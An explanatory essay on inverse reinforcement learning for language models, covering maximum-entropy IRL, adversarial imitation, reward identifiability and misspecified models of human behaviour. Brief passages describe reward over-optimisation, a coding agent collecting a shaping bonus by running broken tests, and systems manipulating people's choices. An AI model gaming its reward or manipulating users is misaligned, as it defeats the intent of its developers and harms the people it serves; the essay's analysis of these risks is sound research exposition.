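# Whether inverse reinforcement learning can scale to frontier language models

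## Inverse reinforcement learning and what scaling it would mean

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of machine-learning methods that infer a reward function from behaviour. A reward function is a rule that scores what an agent does. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an engineer supplies that rule and a computer searches for behaviour that scores well. IRL starts from behaviour, usually a record of what a competent person did, and looks for a reward function that would explain it. Ordinary reinforcement learning can then use that function to train a new agent. Early work on IRL dealt with robots, drivers and economic choices. Researchers now also apply it to large language models, the systems behind chatbots and coding agents, but how large a model it can handle is an open question.

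### Text as a chain of decisions

Reinforcement learning describes an agent that acts in steps. At each step, the agent is in some state, takes an action, and arrives in a new state. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each state. Training changes the policy to increase the total reward the agent receives. The total often includes a discount factor, a number no greater than 1 that shrinks rewards the later they arrive. Mathematicians call this setup a Markov decision process.

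A language model fits this description easily. It writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words ("learning" may be one token, or "learn" followed by "-ing"). *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (Sun and van der Schaar, 2025) spells out the correspondence. The state is the text so far, including the user's prompt, and the action is the next token. The new state is the old text with that token added at the end. The policy is the model itself, which computes probabilities for the next token. The probability of a whole response is the product of the probabilities of its tokens. Starting from "The color of the sky", for example, a policy might complete the sentence in two actions by picking "is" and then "blue". Meta's Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens to choose from at each step, according to *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*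 (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026).

Text has a large advantage over robotics because the result of each action is certain. Engineers can't be sure where a cup will stop when a robot pushes it, so they need either a good simulator or many physical trials. A language model that adds the word "blue" always gets the same text with "blue" on the end. Developers can therefore sample as many responses during training, called rollouts, as they are willing to pay for.

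The reward is missing. Unlike a game of Go, which has a winner, the sentence about the sky has no score, so somebody has to make one. Even the choice of discount factor depends on what people want. Sun and van der Schaar note that at a value of 1, a correct answer of 300,000 tokens is as good as one of 300.

### Where the reward comes from

A language model first learns to predict the next token in a vast body of text. Developers then train it further to make it useful, a stage called post-training. The main post-training methods differ in what data they use and where they get a reward, if they use one.

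Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses demonstrations, which are examples of the desired behaviour. Zeng and colleagues give the case of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. The demonstration is a courteous reply with an apology and a new deadline. SFT trains the model to give such replies high probability, without using a reward. Roboticists have long used the same method, which they call behaviour cloning.

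In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a person compares two replies to the student, the courteous one and one that amounts to "say you were busy", and marks the better one. Developers fit a reward model r to many such comparisons using the Bradley-Terry model, in which the probability that people prefer reply A to reply B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). Equal scores give a probability of 50%, and a one-point lead for A gives about 73%. Reinforcement learning then raises the policy's score under r, with a penalty for drifting from the model it started from.

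That penalty matters because r is only an estimate. If training optimises r strongly enough, the policy produces responses that r scores too highly, and the measured reward keeps rising while the real quality falls. This is called reward over-optimisation, and it is a risk for every method that optimises a learned reward, including IRL.

Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the learned reward with a program that checks the answer, for example by running test cases on code or comparing a number with the known solution. Zeng and colleagues describe one reproduction of DeepSeek-R1, an early openly released reasoning model, in which a fully correct answer earned 2 points, a wrong answer lost 1.5 and a missing answer lost 2. Correct formatting added a point and incorrect formatting subtracted one. RLVR works only on tasks where answers can be checked this way, and it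 rewards only the qualities the program tests. DeepSeek's R1-Zero, which was trained on rule-based rewards alone, mixed languages in its answers, and the company returned to demonstrations and preferences in later stages to fix its prose.

IRL from demonstrations takes the same data as SFT but produces a reward function as well as a policy.

| Method | Data it takes | Reward during training | What it produces |
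|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | Demonstrations | None | A policy |
| RLHF | Human comparisons of responses | A model fitted to the comparisons | A reward model and a policy |
| RLVR | Problems with checkable answers | A program's verdict | A policy |
| IRL from demonstrations | Demonstrations | A function inferred from the demonstrations | A reward function and a policy |

Zeng and colleagues ask why, in the standard recipe, developers learn rewards from comparisons but never from demonstrations, when the mathematics allows both. Part of the answer is that learning rewards from demonstrations is harder to compute, and the oldest and cleanest form of IRL shows why.

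### The maximum-entropy model

The inverse problem arises when someone has a record of expert choices but not of the reasons for them. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, lists economists who watch workers choose between job offers, health researchers who study doctors' treatment decisions, and engineers who record helicopter pilots. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, introduced the first algorithms for the machine-learning version. They also described the full set of reward functions under which a given policy is optimal. That set is large, and it always includes a reward of zero for everything, which makes any behaviour optimal.

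Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, showed how a learner can imitate an expert without resolving the ambiguity. Their motivating example was driving, where it is hard to specify how to trade off speed, distance and comfort. They assumed that the driver's reward is a weighted sum of known features. If a learner's average feature totals equal the expert's, its reward equals the expert's, whatever the weights are. The learner can therefore drive about as well as the expert, though Abbeel and Ng say outright that the method may never recover the expert's reward function.

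Many different policies can match the same feature totals, though, and real people don't act optimally. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) addresses both problems. It uses data from 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh over 12 weeks, covering more than 100,000 miles on a network of over 300,000 road segments. Among all the probability distributions over routes that match the drivers' average feature totals, it chooses the one with the highest entropy, which adds no assumptions beyond what the data require. The probability of a route is then proportional to the exponential of its reward. Equally good routes are equally likely, better routes are exponentially more likely, and poor routes are unlikely but still possible.

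The same model has a step-by-step form, which is the more useful one for text. Suppose that an agent in state s wants a high expected value but also gets a bonus, β times the entropy of its choice, for keeping its options spread. The best policy is then

π(a | s) = exp(Q(s, a)/β) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/β),

where the sum runs over all available actions a′. Q(s, a) is the reward for taking action a now plus the discounted value of the state that follows, and the value of a state is V(s) = β log Σ exp(Q(s, a)/β), a softened version of "the best Q available here". The number β works like a temperature. When one action leads another by 1 in Q, the odds in its favour are about 2.7 to 1 at β = 1, about 7.4 to 1 at β = 0.5, and about 22,000 to 1 at β = 0.1.

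The softened value makes equally good routes equally likely. Ziebart and colleagues illustrate this with three equally good routes from A to B. One leaves A by its own road, while the other two share a road at first and then split. A model that scores each turn by the best route beyond it gives the lone road a probability of 50% and the other two routes 25% each. The softened value adds β log 2 to the shared road because it leads to two routes. This makes the shared road twice as likely as the lone road, so each route has a probability of one third.

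Economists derived the same formula by assuming that the agent always takes the option that is best for it at that moment, but that random shocks the observer can't see shift the value of each option. Kang proves that, with suitable scaling, the two accounts predict identical data, so an observer can't tell from behaviour alone whether a person was hedging or had a momentary reason for the choice.

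For a language model the formula simplifies, because the next state is certain. Take one reward r(x, y) for the whole response y to a prompt x, and replace the entropy bonus with RLHF's penalty for leaving a reference model π_ref. The best policy is

π(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

The reference model's habits are the starting point and the reward tilts them. Z(x) is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1.

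IRL reverses this by looking for the r under which the demonstrations would have been most probable. Following the gradient of that probability raises the reward of the demonstrations and lowers the reward of the responses the policy itself would give, until the two effects balance. In the taxi study, this meant comparing the drivers' feature totals with the model's own.

Z(x) is hard to compute because it sums over every possible response. With a vocabulary of 128,000, there are more than 10^510 responses of a hundred tokens. Ziebart and colleagues could compute their sum because many routes pass through the same road segment, so they could compute each segment's value once and reuse it. This doesn't work for text, because the state is the entire text so far and two different openings never lead to the same state. *rePIRL* (2026), a method for learning rewards for reasoning steps, sets the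 classical approach aside for this reason and describes the sum as intractable for language models. Sampling avoids the full sum, because a batch of rollouts is enough to show roughly what responses the policy would give.

### The adversarial loop

Sampling alone would still leave a slow procedure, since the older algorithms solved a full reinforcement-learning problem after every adjustment of the reward. Ho and Ermon (2016), in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*, started from maximum-entropy IRL and derived a procedure that alternates small steps instead. It borrows from generative adversarial networks, in which one network produces fake images and another tries to spot them. The spotter here is a judge, a classifier that sees a piece of behaviour and outputs D, the probability that it came from the expert. (In Ho and Ermon's own notation the sign is the other way round: D is high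 for the learner's behaviour, and the learner tries to make it small.) For a language model the loop goes like this:

1. Take prompts for which demonstrations exist and sample rollouts from the current policy.
2. Train the judge a little, so that D rises on the demonstrations and falls on the rollouts.
3. Score the rollouts with the judge, for instance by log D, and use the score as the reward in a reinforcement-learning update. Keep the update small, or penalise distance from a reference model, because the judge's score is reliable only near the responses it has seen.
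4. Sample fresh rollouts from the changed policy and go round again.

Early in training, the judge can easily distinguish the policy's outputs from the demonstrations, which may be longer, more polite, or free of some verbal tic. The policy earns reward by closing that gap, and the judge then has to find another difference. Ho and Ermon show that with an ideal judge, this process reduces the Jensen-Shannon divergence, a standard measure of distance, between the learner's behaviour and the expert's. The divergence reaches zero only when the two match. At that point the judge does no better than chance. D is one half for every output, so the judge's final scores can't rank them. Anyone who wants a reusable reward from this process therefore has to consider which version of the judge to keep.

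The original tests used nine simulated control tasks and very small networks, with two hidden layers of 100 units each. On the hardest task, making a simulated humanoid walk, behaviour cloning never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance, while the adversarial method matched the expert at every dataset size. On a simple reaching task, cloning needed fewer demonstrations. The adversarial method needed little expert data, but it used about as many trial runs as it had taken to train the expert from the true reward.

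In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) run the loop on language models with three to four billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network). Their judge is deliberately crude. Its only inputs are eight numbers about the response, including a helpfulness score and a harmlessness score from another model, the mix of topics, and the length. A logistic regression on those numbers, their squares and their products separates demonstrations from rollouts. They refit the judge as the policy changes, because a judge fitted only to the initial policy can keep rewarding differences that have already disappeared. They note that such a small judge does not rule out reward over-optimisation but makes it easier to locate, and they found a shortcut in response length.

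### Two meanings of one name

So far IRL has meant inferring a reward from demonstrations, which is the narrow sense that Wiliński and colleagues use. Other researchers use the term for any method that infers a reward from human data. Sun and van der Schaar include RLHF and direct preference optimisation, which fits the policy to human comparisons without a separate reward model. In a tutorial, van der Schaar and Sun go further and present all language model alignment as an inverse problem, with rewards that come from preferences, demonstrations, yes-or-no feedback and mathematical reasoning.

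The broad sense has a mathematical basis. Zeng and colleagues take the maximum-entropy formula for responses and suppose that a person has only two responses to choose from. The probability of picking A is then π(A | x) divided by π(A | x) + π(B | x), and Z(x) cancels. If the reference model gives both responses the same probability, this reduces to the Bradley-Terry formula of RLHF, up to the scale β. Comparisons and demonstrations are then both choices, differing in whether the person chooses between two responses or among all that could be written. Using comparisons spares RLHF the sum over 10^510 alternatives.

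Zeng and colleagues point out that the adversarial loop also resembles RLHF in its procedure, with two changes. The loop alternates between training the reward and the policy instead of training them in separate stages, and it always ranks the demonstration above the model's own response. This ranking assumes that the demonstration is better, which human comparisons don't require. A person who writes a courteous email has not weighed and rejected every other possible email, and may well have written a mediocre one, but the loop rewards its quirks anyway.

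Whether IRL can scale depends on which sense of the term is meant. In the broad sense, RLHF is arguably already IRL at the largest sizes, and the remaining dispute is whether calling it IRL adds any information. In the narrow sense, the answer depends on evidence about who has inferred a reward from demonstrations, how large the model was, and what the results were. The broad sense seems too inclusive to be useful by itself. If it also covers rewards from graded mathematics, it is hard to name a reinforcement-learning method for language models that it would exclude.

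### Assistance games

Assistance games, also called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), are a related proposal in which a person and a machine act together and share one reward function, but only the person knows it at the start. The person's actions are evidence about the goal, and the machine does best by acting on the evidence so far, which can include asking a question or waiting. The person may also choose an action mainly because it is informative, as a teacher does. A rough everyday example is a coding assistant that asks which of two designs the user prefers before it rewrites a thousand files. Unlike ordinary IRL, which infers the goal from a fixed record of someone doing a task, an assistance game continues the inference while the two work. Both need a human model, meaning an account of how a person acts given a goal, such as the maximum-entropy formula.

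### Why anyone wants an inferred reward

The oldest motive for inverse reinforcement learning is convenience, because people can often show good behaviour when they can't write down what makes it good. Abbeel and Ng made that argument for driving, and Ziebart and colleagues made it for tuning agents in general. It also applies fairly easily to text, since plenty of people can write a helpful answer even though there is no formula for helpfulness.

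For language models, comparisons are a serious alternative to demonstrations. Sun and van der Schaar observe that users and annotators are often better at picking the better of two answers than at writing a full one, and that collecting written answers at scale is prohibitively expensive. Zeng and colleagues likewise say that demonstration data usually cost more than preference data. The argument that good examples are easier to collect than to score therefore holds when the alternative is writing a reward function by hand. It holds against RLHF only where good examples already exist, for instance in years of expert work that nobody has ranked.

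The other motive is to obtain the reward function itself. SFT on a thousand good answers produces a model that writes similar answers, but no description of what those answers have in common. In the classical setting, according to *A Survey of Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018), a reward function is a compact description of preferences that can transfer to another agent, and it remains a useful starting point when the new agent's situation differs mildly. With language models, developers can use a reward function to choose the highest-scoring of several sampled answers, with no further training, or to train another model. They can also inspect it to see, for example, how much length or harmlessness contributes to the score in the eight-number judge of Wiliński and colleagues. Inspecting a judge that is itself a large network would be a research project of its own, and a small readable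 judge may miss most of what makes an answer good.

### Three questions about scale

Frontier scale here means the size and training effort of the leading laboratories' models, which typically have hundreds of billions of parameters or more. Whether IRL can scale to that size is three separate questions, and a positive answer to one is not evidence of a positive answer to the others.

Developers already run rollouts and policy updates for RLHF and RLVR. Adversarial inverse reinforcement learning adds a reward that changes while the policy trains on it, and probably a judge large enough to distinguish an excellent answer from a nearly excellent one. Demonstrations are a less obvious bottleneck. Wiliński and colleagues took theirs from GPT-5.1, a far stronger system than the small models they were training, and Zeng and colleagues mention the same practice with GPT-4. The developer of the world's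 strongest model has no stronger model to copy, so its demonstrations have to come from people or from a selection of the model's own best outputs. On tasks where the model already outperforms the available experts, it is not obvious who should provide the demonstrations.

People hope that inverse reinforcement learning will recover a reward function that captures what the demonstrators wanted, so that it still gives sensible scores on new prompts, for new models and under heavy optimisation. But a training run can finish without errors and produce a reward function that mostly measures length. Good performance by the trained policy can't establish that the reward function is right, because Abbeel and Ng showed that a policy can do nearly as well as the expert while the expert's reward stays unknown.

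A fair test of whether IRL beats simpler training would compare it with SFT on the same demonstrations, and then with RLHF or RLVR where comparisons or checkers are available, using similar compute for each method. IRL could run well at full scale and recover a meaningful reward, but a developer might still get better results by spending the money on more demonstrations and SFT.

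## What behaviour can reveal about a reward

A reward function is identifiable if unlimited demonstrations would single it out, where "unlimited" means enough expert replies to every prompt to give the exact probability of each reply. Identifiability is worth settling before computing requirements, because a larger model can't identify a reward that perfect data leaves ambiguous.

The earliest form of IRL assumes that the expert always acts optimally, and under that assumption the reward is almost completely unidentifiable from behaviour. *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* shows that an all-zero reward always fits. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, add another useless solution, which assigns any positive reward to the action the expert takes and zero to the others. Ng and Russell chose, among the rewards that fit, the one that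 separates the expert's policy most sharply from the alternatives. This produces an answer, but the preference for sharp separation comes from the analyst and isn't supported by the observed behaviour.

Behaviour reveals more about the reward under the maximum-entropy model, because that model assumes the expert makes mistakes. A reward of zero would make every response equally likely, so seeing some responses more often than others rules it out. The frequencies also indicate how much better one response is than another. If an expert picks the second-best response one time in five, we can estimate roughly how close its reward is to that of the best, whereas an expert who never errs shows only which response is best. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, similarly prove that noiseless comparisons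 reveal only the ordering of responses, while comparisons with Bradley-Terry noise also reveal how far apart their scores are. In both cases, the inferred differences may be wrong if the assumed noise model is wrong.

### Potential shaping

Even the maximum-entropy model leaves a gap. Its policy formula can be written as β log π(a | s) = Q(s, a) − V(s). Writing out Q and moving the terms around gives

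r(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + V(s) − γ E[V(s′)],

where γ is the discount factor and E[V(s′)] is the average value of the next state. A perfect record supplies π but says nothing direct about V. Cao and colleagues prove that V can be any function at all. Each choice gives a different reward function, and an agent with any of those rewards would behave exactly as the expert did. Economists had reached the same place earlier: in 2002 Magnac and Thesmar, in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes*, derived the exact degree of underidentification in their own version of the model.

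With n states and k actions in each, the reward function consists of nk numbers. The policy supplies only n(k − 1) independent numbers, because the action probabilities in each state must add up to 1. This leaves n numbers undetermined, one for each state, which explains the size of the gap.

The leftover freedom is called potential shaping and goes back to *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (Ng, Harada and Russell, 1999). A potential Φ assigns a number to every state, and shaping adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. With γ = 1, this is like paying a hiker for every metre climbed and charging the same for every metre descended. All routes between the same two points gain or lose the same amount, so the hiker has no reason to change route. Engineers use shaping because it can speed up learning without changing which behaviour is best, for example by rewarding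 a robot for getting closer to its goal. In IRL this property is a problem, because an observer can't tell whether the expert was rewarded for reaching the goal or for getting closer to it.

### The reward behind a reply

For text, the next state is certain and the discount factor can be 1, because replies end. Cao and colleagues give a version of the theorem for tasks of finite length that covers this case. The reward for a token a, which turns the text s into the longer text s′, is

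r(s, a) = β log π(a | s) + V(s) − V(s′).

Adding this up over a whole reply makes almost all of V disappear. The value of each intermediate text enters once with a minus sign, when a token leads to it, and once with a plus sign, when the next token leaves it. If nothing can be earned after the last token, the final value is zero, and the total is

r(x, y) = β log π(y | x) + V(x).

The term V(x) depends only on the prompt. If β is known, perfect demonstrations therefore determine the total reward of each reply up to one unknown constant per prompt.

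If experts answer a prompt with reply A with probability 0.8 and reply B with probability 0.2, the difference in reward between the replies is β log(0.8/0.2), which is 1.39 at β = 1 and 0.14 at β = 0.1. These probabilities don't determine how that difference arises within the replies. For example, if the prompt is "The color of the sky", the replies are "is blue" (A) and "is grey" (B), and β = 1, the rewards below all predict the 80/20 split.

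| V at the prompt | V after "is" | Reward for "is" | Reward for "blue" | Reward for "grey" | Total, "is blue" | Total, "is grey" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | −0.22 | −1.61 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 0 | 5 | −5 | 4.78 | 3.39 | −0.22 | −1.61 |
| 10 | 5 | 5 | 4.78 | 3.39 | 9.78 | 8.39 |

In the second row, "is" looks like a mistake that "blue" corrects, but in the third row it looks like a good choice. No number of demonstrations can distinguish between the rows. Using token-level rewards to find the step where an argument went wrong therefore requires information from another source, such as an assumption about how rewards are spread across steps.

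The formula also implies that, with perfect data and a maximum-entropy expert, the inferred reward holds the same information as an imitating policy, because an SFT model already computes log π(y | x). Kang reaches this conclusion for an adversarial method whose judge has a built-in reward function. When training succeeds completely, the judge's score equals the logarithm of the expert's choice probability.

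The analyst has to choose two settings in the formula. One is β, because behaviour reveals only the ratio of the reward to β. An error in β cancels out only if the developer retrains with the same β that the inference assumed. Suppose the experts prefer A to B by four to one, and the true β is 0.1 but the analyst assumes 1. The inferred reward gap between A and B is then 1.39 instead of 0.14, and a policy trained on that reward at β = 0.1 chooses A over B by about a million to one.

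The other setting is the reference model. If the analyst assumes that the experts started from the habits of π_ref and shifted them towards higher reward, the inferred reward becomes β log(π(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)) plus the constant. If the reference gives A and B equal probability, the inferred difference between their rewards stays the same. If it gives A a probability of 0.9 and B 0.1, the experts chose A less often than the reference would, and at β = 1 the inferred reward of A is 0.81 below that of B. The same demonstrations can therefore support opposite rankings, depending on the reference the analyst chooses. That choice is natural enough for a model whose training history is recorded, but a person writing an email has no reference model that anyone can look up.

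### Which uses survive

Skalse and colleagues treat both the data and the intended use as functions of the reward. A source of data is good enough for a use if any two rewards that would produce identical data also produce identical results, because any remaining ambiguity about the reward then makes no difference to that use.

Retraining on the same prompts passes this test. Adding a constant to the reward of every reply to a prompt leaves the retrained model's probabilities unchanged, because the constant cancels against the normalizer Z(x). Picking the best of several sampled replies to one prompt also passes, because it depends only on the differences between their rewards. Developers mainly use reward models in these two ways, so the per-prompt constant threatens training much less than the word "unidentifiable" suggests.

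An inferred reward cannot support comparisons between prompts, because it includes an arbitrary constant for each prompt. A company might average the reward by topic and conclude that its model is worse at law than at cookery, but changing the constants could reverse that conclusion without contradicting any of the data. A fixed threshold, such as sending any answer that scores below 2 to a human, fails for the same reason.

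RLHF has this weakness too, because the constant also cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula when both replies answer the same prompt. Skalse and colleagues show that if people also compare complete episodes that begin in different states, a potential can go undetected only if it has the same value in all those starting states. For text, this would mean asking whether a given answer to one question is better than a given answer to another. People may find these comparisons strange, and their judgments would probably be noisy, but only data of this kind relate the prompts to each other.

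Moving the reward to a new setting is even riskier. In plain text generation, the effects of an action never change, but they can for agents that run programs and search the web. Suppose a coding agent learns from experts who always run the tests before they finish. One reward that fits their behaviour rewards working code. Potential shaping gives another, which also adds a bonus for running the tests and subtracts it in the state that the test results normally lead to. The two rewards produce identical behaviour in the original setting. But if the test command breaks and leads to a different state, the second reward never subtracts the bonus, so the agent can collect it by running broken tests.

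Skalse and colleagues prove a more drastic result for rewards that depend on the state an action leads to. Such a reward can be redistributed among an action's possible outcomes without affecting behaviour, as long as the average stays the same. But the average depends on the odds of those outcomes, so for every action whose odds differ between the old and new settings, the average reward in the new setting could be anything. The result covers only rewards of this kind and describes the worst case among those that fit the behaviour, but it rules out a general guarantee that a learned reward will transfer.

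New prompts are a different kind of new setting, because the data contain nothing about states the demonstrators never reached. Skalse and colleagues note that in those states the learned reward depends mostly on the learning algorithm's inductive bias, its built-in tendency to extend a pattern one way rather than another.

### Pinning the constants down

The standard remedy is to watch experts with the same reward in more than one environment. Cao and colleagues prove that two are typically enough to determine the reward up to a constant, if the environments differ sufficiently in their rules or the experts discount the future at different rates. Immediate reward and future value then mix in different proportions in the two cases, so an analyst can separate them. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) restates the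 condition in terms of shaping. The remedy fails if one potential in the first environment and another in the second would alter the reward in the same way.

Text meets that condition for failure. Adding 10 to the reward for the first token of every reply to one prompt would not change any writer's behaviour, however patient the writer, because no reply leads to another prompt. Comparing writers who share a reward but have different discount rates could help to settle how reward is distributed within a reply, if such writers could be found, but it could not reveal constants added for each prompt.

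Economists often assume instead that the reward of one action is known in every state, a remedy Kang traces to Magnac and Thesmar. In a classic study of bus maintenance, that action is replacing the engine, which has a recorded cost. For text, it could be a stock refusal with a reward of zero on every prompt, which would fix all the constants at once. Kang describes this as a normalisation that doesn't limit which preferences the model can express, and that is right when the aim is to explain the recorded behaviour. But using it to compare prompts relies on the strong claim that refusing to give a soup recipe is exactly as good as refusing to help with a burglary.

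Adversarial methods sometimes try to learn the split between reward and potential from the data. According to Kang, this works only if the reward depends on the state alone, the environment is deterministic, its states are suitably connected, and training reaches an exact optimum. Text is deterministic, but each state contains every earlier token, so requiring the reward to depend only on the state excludes almost nothing. Text also lacks the necessary connections. Cao and colleagues show that, for a reward that doesn't change over time, identification from a finite task requires that every state be reachable from the start in the same number of steps. Text doesn't meet this condition, because a state ten tokens past the prompt can be reached only in ten steps, while shorter and longer texts take a different number.

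### One demonstration per prompt

All these theorems assume the probabilities are known. A real dataset often has only one demonstration per prompt, out of a vast number of possible replies. The reward that makes such a dataset most probable is useless because it gives an enormous value to the exact text of each recorded reply and zero to everything else.

Developers avoid this result by fitting a network or a few features, which must score similar replies similarly. The data have little influence on which similarities count. The courteous email to the professor from the previous section fits a reward for courtesy, but it also fits rewards for apologies, for naming a date, for a length of about sixty words, and for sounding like its writer. More prompts and more writers rule out some of these rewards, since not every good reply contains an apology. A reward for a trait that nearly all the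 demonstrations share, such as a certain length, is much harder to rule out.

Rare replies would remain a problem even with many demonstrations per prompt. If a thousand experts answer a prompt and none of them gives reply C, the probability of C may be one in ten thousand or one in 10^40. At β = 1, the corresponding rewards differ by 83 points, compared with a difference of 1.39 between the common replies in the earlier example. Errors of that size could lead to considerable reward over-optimisation.

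### When the demonstrator makes mistakes

The argument so far assumes that the expert is rational apart from noise of a known form. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, examine what can be inferred without that assumption. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p that turns rewards into behaviour. The planner includes the person's skill, bias and forgetfulness. An observer sees only the policy p(R) and must infer both R and p from it.

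Any reward function is compatible with the observed behaviour, because for any R there is a planner that would produce that behaviour from it. The annotator who wrote the courteous email may have wanted to be polite and known how. The annotator may also have wanted to insult the professor and made the worst possible choice at every word, or have wanted nothing and typed out of habit. Observing the annotator in sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity from potential shaping, but it can't resolve this one, because a person who always makes the worst choice will do so in those environments too.

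This ambiguity also limits how well the machine can do in the worst case. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a result on corrupted reward signals to show that, whatever the machine does, some reward function that fits the data would make its loss at least half of the largest loss possible. For example, if the machine has two actions, the first might be worth 1 and the second −1 under R, with the values swapped under −R. Choosing the first action loses nothing if R is right and 2 points if −R is. Tossing a coin loses 1 point on average either way, and no strategy does better in the worst case.

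Scientists face this sort of ambiguity all the time and usually prefer the simplest explanation that fits. Most of Armstrong and Mindermann's paper is about why this doesn't work here. They measure the complexity of a planner-reward pair by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any pair that fits the behaviour can also generate it, by applying the planner to the reward, so no such pair can be much simpler than the behaviour itself. But three absurd pairs come very close to that minimum, because a short program can build each of them from the behaviour:

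- a reward of zero, with a planner that ignores rewards and always outputs the observed behaviour;
- a reward of 1 for whatever the person does and 0 for anything else, with a planner that takes the action with the highest immediate reward;
- the negative of that reward, with a planner that takes the action with the lowest.

A sensible account of a person has to contain much more. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of anchoring, in which an irrelevant number, such as the last digits of a social security number, changes what people will pay for goods. A full account would have to include how strong the effect is and why it seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The sensible pair is therefore probably more complex than the absurd ones. Reversing both its reward and its planner gives another pair that is about as simple, so we can't use simplicity to determine even whether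 people like what they pursue.

The result about mirror images has a short proof, but the claim that every sensible account is complex is a conjecture, which Armstrong and Mindermann support with qualitative arguments. All statements about program length also depend on the programming language. They restrict themselves to "reasonable" languages and concede that defining these is an old open problem. The absurd pairs also differ in how dangerous they are. A machine that maximises the reward in the second pair does what the person would have done, so favouring simplicity might lead to imitation, which would be disappointing for IRL but not catastrophic. A machine that maximises the reward in the third pair does only things the person would never do.

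The alignment researcher Paul Christiano makes a related argument in *The easy goal inference problem is still hard*. He assumes unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. He thinks that even then, finding any reasonable approximation of what the person wants is a wide-open problem. A perfectly accurate model of a person would only allow a machine to mimic that person perfectly, although more accurate models are normally better in machine learning. Doing better than the person requires identifying which parts of the behaviour are mistakes. Christiano therefore considers modelling mistakes the central problem, and he expects a model of them to be as hard to write down as a complete model of human behaviour.

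He still thinks IRL can work in narrow domains, such as driving from one place to another, where people act roughly rationally and a simple error model is about right. He doubts that it works for designing a city or running a company. Language models do both kinds of task. Translating a sentence is narrow, but people make systematic mistakes when advising someone on whether to leave a job, and demonstrations of both may end up in the same dataset.

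### Wrong models of people

In practice, developers assume some model of how people act and hope it is close enough. They usually choose noisy rationality, as in the maximum-entropy model. This assumption fails when people repeat the same error. If annotators keep making the same arithmetic slip, the only explanation under noisy rationality is that they value the wrong answer.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, argue that no realistic model of behaviour will ever be free of error, because a complete one would have to answer many of the main questions of psychology and cognitive science. Most IRL methods assume, for instance, that people discount the future at a constant rate and are neutral towards risk, and extensive evidence contradicts both assumptions. It therefore matters whether a mostly accurate model yields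 a mostly accurate reward, or whether a slight error in the model can ruin it. Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues (2021) that give some support to both possibilities. The experiments found that wrong models of behaviour can cause large errors in the inferred reward, and that these errors shrink as the models improve.

Freedman and colleagues (2020) studied what happens when reward inference is wrong about the options a person was choosing from, a mistake that seems almost unavoidable with text. In some cases the consequences for the inferred reward are catastrophic. The maximum-entropy formula assumes that an annotator chooses among all possible emails, which no annotator does. If a brilliant reply never occurs to the annotator, the formula treats its absence as evidence against it. The better the reply is compared with what annotators can think of, the more consistently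 it will be missing, and the more confidently the method will underrate it.

The noise level, β, is another weak point, because it surely varies. Suppose experts write carefully about medicine, where the true β is 0.1, and casually about films, where it is 1. An 80/20 split between two replies then means a reward difference of 0.14 on a medical prompt and 1.39 on a film prompt. An analyst who assumed a single β for both topics would infer equal differences and misjudge their relative size by a factor of ten.

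Skalse and Abate point out that the inferred preferences needn't be the real ones if the goal is only imitation. A mismatch becomes a problem when the policy is supposed to go beyond the demonstrations it learned from, or when somebody reads the reward function as a description of what people want.

Behaviour is harder to interpret when the machine learning from it can also influence it. Armstrong and Mindermann mention advertising systems that manipulate people into buying a product and then infer that they like it. In their formalism, that inference is one pair of planner and reward that fits the data. In another pair, the person's preferences never changed and the manipulation made them act against those preferences. Both pairs produce the same purchases, so behaviour alone isn't enough to distinguish a persuasive chatbot from a helpful one.

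### Learning the biases, or hedging against them

One reply is to model human planning more realistically. In *Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents*, Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues model people as having limited foresight, so that they plan a little, act, and plan again. Their system can infer a goal from actions that fail to reach it, which are hard to explain if we assume perfect rationality. This is consistent with Armstrong and Mindermann's theorem, which applies to an observer who makes no assumptions about the planner. The system assumes limited foresight, which helps to the extent that people actually plan this way.

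Writing down every bias by hand would take too long, so researchers have also tried to learn the biases from data. But the same data must then determine both the biases and the reward. Shah and colleagues (2019) tried two ways to address this. One starts with a planner close to noisy rationality and lets it adapt to the behaviour. The other trains the planner on tasks where the reward is known, then uses it on tasks where the reward is unknown. Armstrong and Mindermann call the first a promising start, but Skalse and Abate report that learning the biases and the reward in separate steps brings significant practical difficulties.

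The second idea could also be applied to text. A developer could collect demonstrations on mathematics problems, where a program can check the answers, and use them to learn a planner that captures human mistakes. The developer could then use that planner to correct for mistakes in demonstrations of legal or medical advice. This assumes that people make similar kinds of mistakes in both settings, which seems doubtful because an arithmetic slip has little in common with overconfidence about a diagnosis.

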